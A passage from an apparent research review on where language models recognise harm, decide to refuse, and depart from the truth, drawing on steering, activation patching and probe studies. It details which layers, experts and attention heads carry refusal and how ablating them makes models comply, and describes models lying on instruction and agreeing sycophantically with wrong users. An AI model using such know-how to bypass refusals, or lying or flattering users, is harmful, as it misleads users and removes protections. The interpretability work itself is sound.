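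A reader of the researchers' post about the work objected that "No" is not a refusal here, because it answers the question instead of declining to. On this view, the refusal direction failed to produce a refusal, which casts doubt on whether it controls refusal at all. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test was the rate of "No" answers. They explained that the direction is named for its effect, which is to favour words that convey refusal in a given context, and agreed that this may be shallower than a concept of declining. They added that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the steered model may decline or may still answer with something like "No".

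The separation between the two directions still holds despite the objection, because they had different effects on the same question. But the objection does weaken the idea that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline. The direction might instead only make refusing words more likely, and a test with two permitted answers cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

Attempts to replicate the result have partly succeeded. Reblitz-Richardson added the harmfulness direction to Qwen2.5-14B and reversed 33 per cent of its judgements. In Llama-3.1-8B, a first attempt reversed 23 per cent, but a second, which matched steering strength and used a random direction for comparison, reversed none. The harmfulness and refusal directions were also largely separate in GPT-OSS-20B, with a cosine of 0.16 between harmfulness measured at the instruction and refusal measured further downstream. This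 separation depends on measuring each direction at its own position. When the same study measured both at the instruction, the cosine was 0.977, because the sets of prompts that define them overlap heavily there.

One signal can also change without the other. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, lower the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also hardly changed the harmfulness signal, so they proposed using that signal as a safeguard called Latent Guard. *HARC* (2026) also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable and introduces a training method that ties them together.

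### One harm signal in six languages

If recognition and refusal are separate, a model could recognise harm and still fail to refuse. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for this in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. Multilingual models often refuse a harmful request in English but comply with it in a less common language. The model might not recognise the harm in that language, or it might recognise it and still not refuse.

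Sarvam-30B has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. It is a mixture-of-experts model. From layer 1 on, each layer has 128 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses six of them for each token. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Kompella and Mahajan used 100 pairs of prompts, each pairing a malicious prompt with a similar benign one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They computed a harm direction from these prompts. They computed the refusal direction separately, by comparing, at the point where the model gives its verdict, replies that refused with replies that complied.

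Activations in the middle of the network carry less information about the language of the prompt. A probe identified the language 99.6 per cent of the time at layer 1, 40 per cent at layer 11 and 96 per cent at layer 18, while guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time. At layer 11 the model represents harm in almost the same way in all six languages, since the harm directions of the five Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with English.

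A weaker harm signal could account for some of the missing refusals in languages other than English. The harm direction has a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages, and probes detect harm about seven percentage points more accurately in English. Kompella and Mahajan's conclusion that the safety gap is not a failure to detect harm is therefore slightly too strong.

The difference between refusing and complying is nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. Its length grows from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, which Kompella and Mahajan take as a sign that the model produces the refusal in its later layers.

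Neither figure is strong evidence alone. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are close to a right angle, so the low cosine shows little more than that the refusal signal isn't just an amplified harm signal. Residual-stream vectors also usually get longer as layers add to them, and Kompella and Mahajan describe layer 18 as an outlier in length, so part of the growth may have nothing to do with refusal.

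### One injection and many

In a more informative, causal test, Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass and used the logit lens to track the log-probability of refusal words through the remaining layers.

| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | −6.05 | −10.60 | −17.51 | −38.39 |
| Harm direction added at layer 10 | −4.35 | −8.98 | −16.89 | −39.70 |
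| Difference | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

They describe the effect as fading within about two layers. By their figures, it was almost intact at layer 12, had fallen by more than half at layer 14 and was gone at the output. Adding the direction at several layers made the effect last only one or two layers longer.

The output values suggest another explanation for the failure. A log-probability of −38.39 is a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-17}$, so the unsteered model was extremely unlikely to produce a refusal word at this position. A reasoning model normally starts with its reasoning, so the test may have looked for a refusal too early.

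Repeating the injection worked much better. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 for every token the model generated, it refused 65 per cent of the malicious requests it had previously answered (95 per cent confidence interval 50 to 78), but only 4 per cent of benign requests. A random direction of the same length caused refusals in about 13 per cent of the malicious cases, so the effect is mostly specific to harm. They conclude that the refusal develops during generation. One plausible mechanism is that the altered vectors change the reasoning the model writes, and later tokens build on that reasoning.

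They also repeated this experiment at other layers, with the same steering setting:

| Layer steered | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Replies changed to refusals | 87% | 93% | 80% | 47% | 29% |

Kompella and Mahajan place the commitment at layers 11 to 12, a relative depth of about 0.6. This depth applies to adding the harm direction at every generated token. The influence of steering drops steeply there but does not disappear, since steering at layer 14 still caused more refusals than the random direction had at layer 10. If the added vector had the same length at each layer, some of the drop could also occur because the model's own vectors are longer in later layers, making the addition relatively smaller. The figure of 80 per cent at layer 10, compared with 65 per cent in the main experiment, gives an idea of the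 noise.

Adding the refusal direction itself produced at most one success in five attempts. This contrasts with the results of Arditi and colleagues, who used a different direction. They compared harmful with harmless prompts and read the activations before the reply began. Kompella and Mahajan compared refusals with compliance at the verdict, so their direction may capture what a refusal looks like after the model has settled on it.

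### Which blocks write the refusal, and what it costs to change them

Since layers only add to the residual stream, researchers can split the final score of a refusal word into contributions from each block. In Sarvam-30B, the experts in layers 14 to 16 raised the score. At the end, large contributions partly cancelled: −3.0 from layer 17's experts, +2.5 from layer 18's experts and −2.0 from layer 18's attention block. Kompella and Mahajan then used gradients to estimate how each block affects the score, including its effect through later blocks. Nearly all the effect came from layer 18, with +9.5 from the experts and −8.9 from attention. They call the experts the writer of the refusal and the attention block its opposer.

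Layer 18, the last layer, feeds directly into the word scores, so any attribution that starts from a word's score tends to favour that layer. The result identifies the blocks that produce the word, but it is not evidence that the model chooses between refusing and complying in the last layer. The steering sweep suggests that the model mostly makes that choice earlier.

The experts may help explain the difference between languages. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use correlated most with harm. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18, which is roughly what chance would produce. A harm signal common to the languages is therefore handled by almost entirely different experts at the later layer, and refusal could fail in one language while still working in the others. This evidence is correlational,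 and the study didn't test the idea by changing one language's experts.

The next table compares ways of raising refusal. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so a ratio well above 1 means the intervention has damaged the model's general ability. The shared expert processes every token.

| Intervention | Malicious requests changed to refusals | Perplexity relative to the original model |
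|---|---|---|
| Halve the output of layer 18 attention | 54% | 1.09 |
| Cut that output to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double the output of the layer 18 experts | 50% | 2.16 |
| Triple the output of the layer 18 shared expert | 0% | 23.7 |
| Edit eight attention heads | 3% | 1.01 |
| Remove four attention heads | 0% | 0.94 |
| Add the harm direction at layer 10 for every token | 65% | not measured |

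Of the effective changes, weakening the block that opposes refusal had the fewest side effects, making the model refuse only one of 35 benign requests. Strengthening the experts garbled the text, so the 50 per cent for doubling them, which comes from only six prompts, does not represent clean refusals. Editing individual attention heads did little, since the unmodified model already refused 3 per cent of these requests, but many of those replies reached the length limit before the model gave a verdict. The prompts also differ between rows, so small differences in the results mean little.

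Kompella and Mahajan checked part of this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28 per cent of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7 per cent in English. It too had experts in its last layer that write the refusal, and an attention block at layer 40 that opposes them. Strengthening the experts raised refusals by 24 percentage points, to 59 per cent, but strengthening them further did not help. Qwen3-30B-A3B does not write out its reasoning, so this check could not test whether refusal builds up over generated tokens. The evidence for that claim comes only from Sarvam-30B, and a language model judged what counted as a refusal.

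### Removing harm in Llama, OLMo and Qwen

All of these interventions raise refusal. To find out when a model stops depending on harm that it has already recognised, an experimenter has to remove the harm, as Reblitz-Richardson did by swapping activations between matched requests. A typical pair contrasts embezzling an employer's funds with managing them honestly. The table gives the size of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers:

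| Layer patched | 8 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in refusal signal when harm is removed | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.20 | −0.014 |
| Reliable effect | yes | yes | yes | no |

At layer 16, adding harm raised the signal by 0.142 and moved it in the expected direction in 81 per cent of cases. Removing harm moved it in the expected direction in only 51 per cent. The 36 pairs in this test came from a range of severity where Llama refuses about half the time, so the signal had room to move either way. The sizes of the effects are less dependable than the pattern, because a fuller experiment at layer 12 gave −0.57 instead of −0.11.

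In OLMo-3-7B, removing harm at layer 16 of 32 still changed the signal by −0.62. Qwen2.5-7B responded to both adding and removing harm at layer 14 of 28, so the three models behave differently at the same relative depth, 0.5. For OLMo and Qwen, this depth is only a lower limit. Their commitment depth could be anywhere between the midpoint and the output, because there are no results from later layers.

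These findings are compatible with the Sarvam-30B sweep. Adding harm still works at a relative depth of 0.5 in Llama-3.1-8B and loses much of its effect at about 0.6 in Sarvam-30B. The earlier commitment in Llama appears when harm is removed, which Kompella and Mahajan did not test. The interventions also differed in timing, with Reblitz-Richardson patching the prompt before the reply began and Kompella and Mahajan steering every generated token.

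Reblitz-Richardson also tested which information refusal depends on by restricting the patch to directions that distinguish moral from neutral content and measuring how much of the full patch's effect remained. At layer 12 of Llama, 85 per cent of the effect on refusal remained, close to the 79 per cent for the model's moral judgements. The harm direction alone preserved 59 per cent. In OLMo, the figures for refusal and judgement were 43 and 53 per cent at layer 12, and 24 and 66 per cent at layer 16. Llama's refusals seem to draw on moral content more generally, while OLMo's seem to depend more narrowly on harm, although the confidence interval for the difference between refusal and judgement in OLMo includes zero.

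Reblitz-Richardson suggests that models whose refusals draw on broader information may commit to refusing in earlier layers. This remains a hypothesis because it is based on three models that also differ in developer, size and training.

In OLMo, many components contribute to the refusal signal. The most important attention head accounts for 11.7 per cent of the heads' contribution, the top ten account for 45 per cent, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80 per cent. The top ten all lie in layers 11 to 16. In Sarvam-30B, nearly all of the contribution came from the last layer, but the two studies traced different things. Reblitz-Richardson traced contributions to an internal refusal signal at layer 16 of OLMo, so later layers could not appear in the result. Kompella and Mahajan traced contributions to the score of a word at Sarvam-30B's output.

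### Late layers and the wording of a refusal

If the layers around the middle of a model determine that it will refuse, its later layers still have to produce the wording. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, used a sparse autoencoder to find harm-related features at each of layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B-IT, then ablated them. The features at layer 9 responded mostly to procedural content, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while those at layer 31 responded to apologies and safety warnings.

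A language model then sorted the replies to 20 harmful prompts into first-person refusals, deflections and neither.

| Harm-related features ablated at | First-person refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer 9 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Layer 20 | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Layer 31 | 75% | 15% | 10% |

After the ablation at layer 31, some replies changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". This fits the idea that late layers control the form of a refusal. The ablation also made the model somewhat more compliant, so these features affect more than style. It affected prompts about the model's own instructions too, which suggests that the features serve refusals in general. But each reply accounts for 5 per cent, so layers 20 and 31 differ by only a few replies.

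Khindkar and Povarova then added the harm direction at layer 20 on ten prompts that asked for the model's hidden instructions, which it already refused to reveal. The model still refused more than 80 per cent of them, but words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions instead gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. The count includes stock phrases like "I cannot provide", so part of the increase is a change in stock wording rather than in reasoning.

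This second experiment complicates the idea that layers at different depths handle separate tasks. A change at layer 20, just before the middle, altered the wording but mostly left the decision to refuse intact. Strong steering at later layers tended to garble the text, and a setting that caused no garbling at layer 20 garbled every reply at layer 31. Late layers may still produce the wording, but the middle layers already contain information that shapes it.

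Refusal words also become visible in the later layers of a model that takes images as well as text. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, applied the logit lens to LLaVA-v1.6-13B, whose language model has 40 layers. On harmful inputs, the total probability of refusal words was 0.05 per cent at layer 12, 1.4 per cent at layer 16 and 19.6 per cent by layer 37, while on harmless inputs it stayed below 2.5 per cent.

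Activation patching pointed to earlier layers. The component that converts the image into vectors for the language model had the largest effect, followed by attention in layers 13 to 16 and feed-forward blocks in layers 17 and 19. Most of the components that influence the refusal therefore act well before the lens shows the full rise in refusal words, which is consistent with the model choosing to refuse before it expresses the refusal.

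None of these components seems to be uniquely necessary. When Elluru and colleagues removed half the weights in the 30 highest-ranked components, 32.5 per cent of the replies were coherent refusals, compared with 32.6 per cent when they did the same to random components. This suggests that a component can strongly influence refusal in a patching experiment without being the only route to it. However, the model refused only 39 per cent of the time even before pruning.

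*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, by Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), appears to support a late location more directly. In six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models, they replaced the activations of harmful prompts with those of harmless counterparts and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved towards those of the harmless prompt. The effect was near zero in the middle layers, positive in late layers (mostly through feed-forward blocks) and negative in the last layer. They conclude that late feed-forward blocks produce the signal to refuse and that the last layer acts on it.

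The experiment did not measure refusal. Replacing "bomb" with "book" changes the topic as well as the harmfulness, and the next-token probabilities reflect both. In the worked example, the intervention changed the model's most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter", neither of which is related to refusing. Also, four of the six models are base models, which lack the training that teaches chat models to refuse.

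If the method replaces every token's vector at a layer, as described, nothing from the harmful prompt reaches later layers. The prediction should then exactly match the harmless prompt's, whichever layer is used. Values near zero or below mean that the replacement covered less than the description implies, or that the two prompts' tokens did not line up. The results are therefore weak evidence of where refusal arises.

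### How far "recognised in the middle, written late" holds

Relative depth makes the more reliable measurements easier to compare:

| Model | Measurement | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | Patched layers with the largest effect on refusal | 0.33–0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Removing harm stops working | 0.44–0.50 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Removing harm still works | 0.50 |
| Sarvam-30B | Adding harm loses much of its effect | 0.53–0.63 |
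| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Ablating harm-related features still weakens refusal | 0.74 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | Refusal words reach about 20 per cent under the lens | by 0.93 |
| Sarvam-30B | Blocks that write the refusal word | 0.95 |

It would be more accurate to say that a model recognises harm by the middle layers than in them. Adding the harm direction to Sarvam-30B at a relative depth of 0.26 led to refusals in 87 per cent of cases, so later layers can use a harm signal that arrives in the first third of the network. These experiments do not show when the model forms the signal on its own.

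The evidence that refusal is "written late" is strong for the words of a refusal but weaker for the choice to refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the harm signal no longer changes that choice by the middle layers, and in Sarvam-30B, adding a harm signal has less effect soon after the midpoint. OLMo-3-7B could commit much later, and in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an intervention three-quarters of the way through the layers still made some replies more compliant. The phrase also doesn't account for generation, since in a model that reasons before it answers, a refusal that appears late in the layers of one pass may follow from what the model wrote hundreds of tokens earlier.

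## When an answer departs from what the model represents as true

Unlike a refusal, a false answer looks the same as a correct one. The model may lack the fact, or it may represent the fact internally and still answer otherwise, for example because it was instructed to lie or because the user has stated a mistaken opinion. Researchers call the tendency to agree with a user's opinion, even a wrong one, sycophancy. To find the layer where such an answer departs from the truth, they first need an internal signal for what the model represents as true, and some probes that seem to provide one may be detecting something else.

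### Three properties that a truth probe may be reading

Suppose a model labels statements "True" or "False" and follows every instruction perfectly, whether to be honest or to lie.

| Statement | Instruction | Is the statement true? | Model's answer | Is the answer correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | be honest | yes | "True" | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | be honest | no | "False" | yes |
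| Paris is in France | lie | yes | "False" | no |
| Paris is in Australia | lie | no | "True" | no |

Under the honest instruction, the model says "True" exactly when the statement is true, so a probe trained only on honest answers may be detecting either the statement's truth or the word the model is about to say. Training a probe only on answers given under the lying instruction doesn't help, because the word is then always the opposite of the truth, and a linear probe for truth predicts the word perfectly if the signs of its weights are flipped. In this example, whether the answer is correct depends only on the instruction.

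Researchers can test whether a probe tracks a statement's truth or the word the model is about to produce by training the probe on honest answers and applying it to lies. A probe that tracks truth will still work, while one that tracks the upcoming word will label true statements false and false ones true.

Another option is to give the model a bare statement instead of a question. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, recorded activations at the statement's full stop, where the model has no answer to prepare. The truth of a statement and the correctness of an answer may still share a representation. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on question answering, including trivia answers that the model had generated.

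### How a truth direction forms

Poulis and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

On statements like "The city of Paris is in France", the probe was almost perfect from layer 4. On negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe had an AUROC close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, so it ranked false statements above true ones nearly every time. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

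A model of truth-related activations, proposed by Bürger and colleagues in 2024, helps explain the reversal:

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ is multiplied by $\tau$ alone, and the second direction $t_P$ is multiplied by $\tau p$. This product is +1 for both "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated.

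Poulis and colleagues say the early probes capture a sentence's polarity, meaning whether it is negated. Based on the equation, $t_P$ can be read more exactly as tracking whether the statement would be true without the "not". A signal for negation alone would have scored 0.5 on the negated statements, since all of them contain "not". A score near 0 suggests that the early layers match Paris with France but have not yet applied the negation.

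At layer 7, a relative depth of 0.22, $t_P$ explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation and $t_G$ about 10 per cent. At layer 12 each explained about 33 per cent, and by the middle layers $t_G$ dominated. Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, so their two-dimensional picture of truth seems to describe a transition between layers.

This may also affect the results of Bao and colleagues, who chose layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B because true and false statements were furthest apart at that layer, relative to the spread within each group. Probes trained on affirmative statements transferred to negated ones on four of six topics in that model, on none in Llama-2-7B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. That may be right, but they tested only one layer per model, and a slightly higher layer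 might have given Llama-3.1-8B a better result. They did rule out that the probes create the direction themselves, because AUROC at layer 12 was 0.50 to 0.58 with randomly initialised weights, against 1.0 with the trained weights.

The depth at which truth becomes readable also varies with the task. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts worked best in early to middle layers, while probes for sums like "37 + 15 = 52" worked best much later. In counting tasks, the signal appeared early for statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", where the model can check each city separately, and late for lists of five cities, where it has to count.

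These probes are trained on labels that mark whether a statement is true. When the model gets a sum wrong, its representation disagrees with the label, so a probe may do poorly on arithmetic because the model does. For simple facts, the results imply that when Llama-3.1-8B departs from the truth, it can use a general truth signal only from around the middle layers onward.

### False demonstrations and the critical layer

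The idea that models compute the right answer and then discard it comes largely from *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023). They gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task in which each class was consistently labeled with another class's name. Then they used the logit lens to read the model's answer to a new example at every layer.

Accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the worked examples were right or wrong. In later layers, it rose with right examples and fell with wrong ones. Halawi and colleagues define the critical layer as the layer where the gap between the two accuracies first reaches half its final size.

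| Model | Layers | Critical layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 13–14 | 0.46–0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 13–17 | 0.41–0.53 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 9 | 0.28 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B-Instruct | 44 | 10–13 | 0.23–0.30 |

When the worked examples in the prompt were wrong, reading the answer from a middle layer could be more accurate than running the whole model, an effect called overthinking. Averaged over 14 datasets, GPT-J got 37.4 per cent right when it ran in full and 47.7 per cent when its answer was read after layer 16. GPT2-XL gained under three points and GPT-NeoX under one, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

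In GPT-J, the harm from wrongly labelled examples came from attention. Removing only the attention heads after layer 16 helped as much as removing the whole layers, while removing only the feed-forward blocks hardly helped. Using a separate toy task, Halawi and colleagues identified five heads that attended to earlier examples of the same class and copied their wrong labels. Disabling these heads closed the accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong labels by 38.9 per cent on average.

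A further control replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" on one dataset with "A" and "B". Middle layers beat chance despite the wrong examples when the labels were the ordinary words, but not when they were arbitrary letters. The middle layers therefore seem to favour the word with the right meaning before later heads override it by promoting the copied label.

With correct examples, GPT-J scored 64.0 per cent after layer 16. Wrong examples lowered its score by 16 points at that depth and by 28 points at the output, so more than half of the harm was already present by layer 16, before the layers that supposedly cause it.

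### Lying on instruction

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) prompted Llama-2-70b-chat to label easy statements true or false, either honestly or by lying. They chose statements that a smaller model already labelled with confidence, and wrote the opening words of the reply so that the next token would be "True" or "False". Accuracy could exceed 95 per cent with honest prompts and often fell below 5 per cent with the best lying prompts. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so a model can score this low only if it uses the truth to choose the wrong answer.

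One experiment copied the outputs of the attention heads from honest runs into lying runs, five layers at a time, over the last 25 tokens. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2 to 63 per cent. The model has 80 layers, so these layers sit at a relative depth of 0.24 to 0.29.

Within those layers, 46 heads accounted for the effect, under one per cent of the model's total. Patching only these heads gave 83 per cent accuracy on a set of scientific facts, better than patching all the heads in the five layers. The researchers had picked the heads using 50 statements and one pair of prompts, but the patch also worked with other lying prompts. It was less reliable on other topics. Under the original prompt, accuracy on statements about inventions was only 40 per cent.

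Token position also matters here. When Campbell and colleagues patched the 46 heads at only the last token, accuracy on the scientific facts was 8.8 per cent, barely above the 4.4 per cent without patching. Accuracy was 35 per cent when they patched the last five tokens and 70 per cent when they patched the last fifteen. Much of the relevant computation therefore takes place before the last token, and an experiment limited to that token would have missed it.

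They also ran the transfer test. Many probes trained on honest runs stayed accurate on lying runs in the early to middle layers, at up to about 90 per cent. After about layer 23, accuracy for many of them fell as low as 10 per cent. By the logic of the table above, these probes track the statement's truth before that layer and something closer to the next word after it.

Attention in layers 45 to 75 contributed most of the difference between the model's scores for the answers "True" and "False", and layers before 40 contributed little or nothing. Relying on those scores would place the lie in the second half of the network, some 20 layers after the point where Campbell and colleagues could reverse it. The 46 heads in layers 19 to 23 might invert the truth signal, or they might carry the instruction to lie to the tokens where later layers use it. Replacing their outputs would restore honesty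 in both cases, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, reach a different conclusion for smaller models. They trained separate probes for honest, neutral and deceptive prompts to predict the model's instructed answer. Under all three kinds of prompt, probe accuracy peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and near layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They infer that the factual signal persists and that later layers produce the lie by changing which token scores highest.

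The evidence doesn't support that inference. A separate probe for each instruction can predict the answer from the statement's truth, reversing the prediction when the instruction is to lie, so equal accuracy across instructions doesn't show when the answer changes. Long and colleagues describe a single boundary that predicts the instructed answer under every prompt. If such a boundary existed, it would have to track the answer regardless of the statement's truth, so the change would come before that layer, not after it.

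Long and colleagues' second measurement points to earlier layers. They used sparse autoencoders to compare the average features under honest and deceptive prompts, and in Llama the two diverged most sharply at layers 10 to 16. The averages for honest and neutral prompts stayed close throughout. But these averages combine true and false statements, so the shift may only reflect the different wording of the instructions, and the researchers ran no causal test. The deceptive prompt also affected the models unevenly. On plain affirmative statements, it cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 97 to 10 per cent, but Mistral-7B still answered 92 per cent correctly.

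### The turning point in sycophancy

A model can flatter a user by agreeing with a wrong opinion, even without an instruction to lie. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models of up to about 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions that began with the user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average.

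To see when this happens, they took the logit-lens scores of the four answer letters at each layer and rescaled them. If $l_x$ is the score of option $x$, and $l_{\text{low}}$ and $l_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest of the four, the option's decision score is

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}} + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The lowest-ranked letter gets 0 and the highest almost exactly 1.

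In layers 1 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer stood out, whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion. The two answers separated around layers 16 to 19, where the correct answer gained if the opinion was absent and the user's answer gained if it was present. With the opinion present, the influence of the user's answer became dominant near layer 19, a relative depth of 0.59.

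The decision score does not reflect how far apart the letters' lens scores are, which limits what this result can show. Lens scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 yield the same decision scores as 0, 5, 10 and 15. A middling average in the early layers therefore means that the order of the letters varied between questions, and a high average later means that one option led consistently, but neither average measures how strongly the model favoured an option.

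Wang and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens predictions with and without the opinion. It stayed near zero through the middle layers and, by their description, peaked around layer 23 in Llama. They interpret the delay as a two-step process in which the output preference shifts first and a deeper change in the representation follows. A simpler explanation is that the later peak may just mark the layers where the answer letters begin to receive substantial probability in the lens predictions. The divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it stays small while those letters have little probability, even if their order has already changed.

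The patching experiment used the layer with the greatest divergence, but this is given as layer 32, the last one, which contradicts the earlier figure of 23. Copying the activation from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36 per cent. The reverse copy raised sycophancy to 47 per cent in runs without an opinion. But copying the activation after the last layer always carries over the other run's answer, so the experiment confirms that the two runs end differently without showing at which layer they diverge.

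In Wang and colleagues' curves, the correct answer never gained a strong preference at any layer when the prompt contained an opinion. They write that the opinion prevents this preference from emerging. This seems to conflict with their abstract, where they call sycophancy a "structural override of learned knowledge", because the correct answer was never ahead in the predictions and so had no lead to lose. The word "override" could still apply if the model represents the correct answer in a form that the lens misses, but the decision score provides no evidence of that.

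They conclude just as broadly that models do not encode a user's expertise. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert changed the sycophancy rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model, and the activations for the three levels of expertise overlapped at layer 32. But Okamoto and Sarti could read a user's expertise at layer 8 of Llama-3.3-70B and barely at all by layer 40, so its absence from the last layer is little evidence that earlier layers lack it.

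### Pressure from other models

*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) reports a better-placed patching experiment on the same Llama model, in which other AI models argue for a wrong answer. The experiment used 400 humanities questions to which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the right answer with over 80 per cent probability, and added arguments from three other models that all defended the same wrong option. Llama switched to that option on 75.75 per cent of the questions, and on 97.75 per cent when the arguments appeared as its own earlier messages.

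The consensus mattered more than the arguments. Without model names or a closing line that declared agreement, the same arguments changed 35.75 per cent of the answers. Restoring only the closing line raised this to 81 per cent. When one of the three models argued for the correct answer, the rate fell from 75.75 to 5.25 per cent.

To locate the effect, they copied the vector at the end of the prompt from a run without the arguments into a run with them, one layer at a time. The arguments had lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.764, and the table shows how much of that loss each copy reversed.

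| Layer patched | 10–12 | 14 | 16 | 18 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 0.31–0.38 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 and above |
| Share of the loss restored | none | 38% | 87% | 97% |

This kind of copy is expected to produce a plateau near the output, so what matters is how early the plateau begins. When the experimenters insert a clean answer at layer 18, the other models' arguments have almost no influence on it, even though layers 19 to 32 can still attend to them. Within the window, the effect came from attention, and the feed-forward blocks made no detectable difference.

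The clean vector had no protective effect at layers 10 to 12 because it did not yet contain an answer, so later layers built one from the pressured prompt. This null result therefore doesn't mean that the pressured run still had the correct answer at that depth. The answer enters the vector over layers 14 to 18 with or without pressure. Aravindan and Kejriwal also placed this model's hard decision layer at 18 in ordinary multiple-choice questions. The arguments seem to act while the model selects an answer rather than afterward.

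Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that pressure from several models acts earlier than a single user's opinion, which Wang and colleagues placed in late layers. This difference may come from their methods. Under the logit lens, the wrong answer overtakes the correct one at layer 17 with pressure from several models and near layer 19 with a single user's opinion. Only Kumarappan and Mujoo patched layers where copying activations could have failed to change the answer.

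They also trained probes on the clean runs to predict the correct letter, then applied them to the pressured runs. At the last layer, accuracy was 18.75 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In the clean runs, the correct letter was also the one the model was about to produce, so the probes could have learned to predict either. The below-chance accuracy suggests that they learned to predict the letter the model was about to produce, so it isn't evidence that the model no longer represents the correct answer.

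Sycophancy is present before training from human feedback, which many researchers blame for it because such training rewards replies that people like. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models, which have had no such training, with the instruction-tuned versions from four families under three kinds of pressure. The base models gave in at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons. Tuning can even reduce sycophancy. Qwen's rate under the most effective framing they compared fell from 92 per cent in the base model to 37.9 per cent after tuning.

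### Was the correct answer ever ahead?

A strict override requires the correct answer to rank first at some layer and then fall behind another answer at a later one. A weaker claim is that the model represents somewhere that the user is wrong while agreeing with them. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) offers evidence for both.

Pandey compared two sets of prompts in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one set, a user stated a right or wrong answer and asked, "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judged whether a statement was true or false. Pandey measured how much each attention head's output changed between the right and wrong versions, and ranked the heads separately for each set. In Gemma-2-2B, the two rankings shared 13 of their top 15 heads. Across the twelve models, the median overlap was 67 per cent. The heads that were important when models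 lied on instruction also overlapped with those for sycophancy, by 25 to 74 per cent in the seven models tested.

Disabling the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy on true-or-false statements hardly changed (69 and 70 per cent). This fits the idea that the heads carry a signal that the user is wrong, and that Gemma needs this signal to disagree. Qwen3-8B had agreed with every wrong opinion before the same edit, and did so 61 percentage points less often after it. The heads appear to matter in both models, but their role differs.

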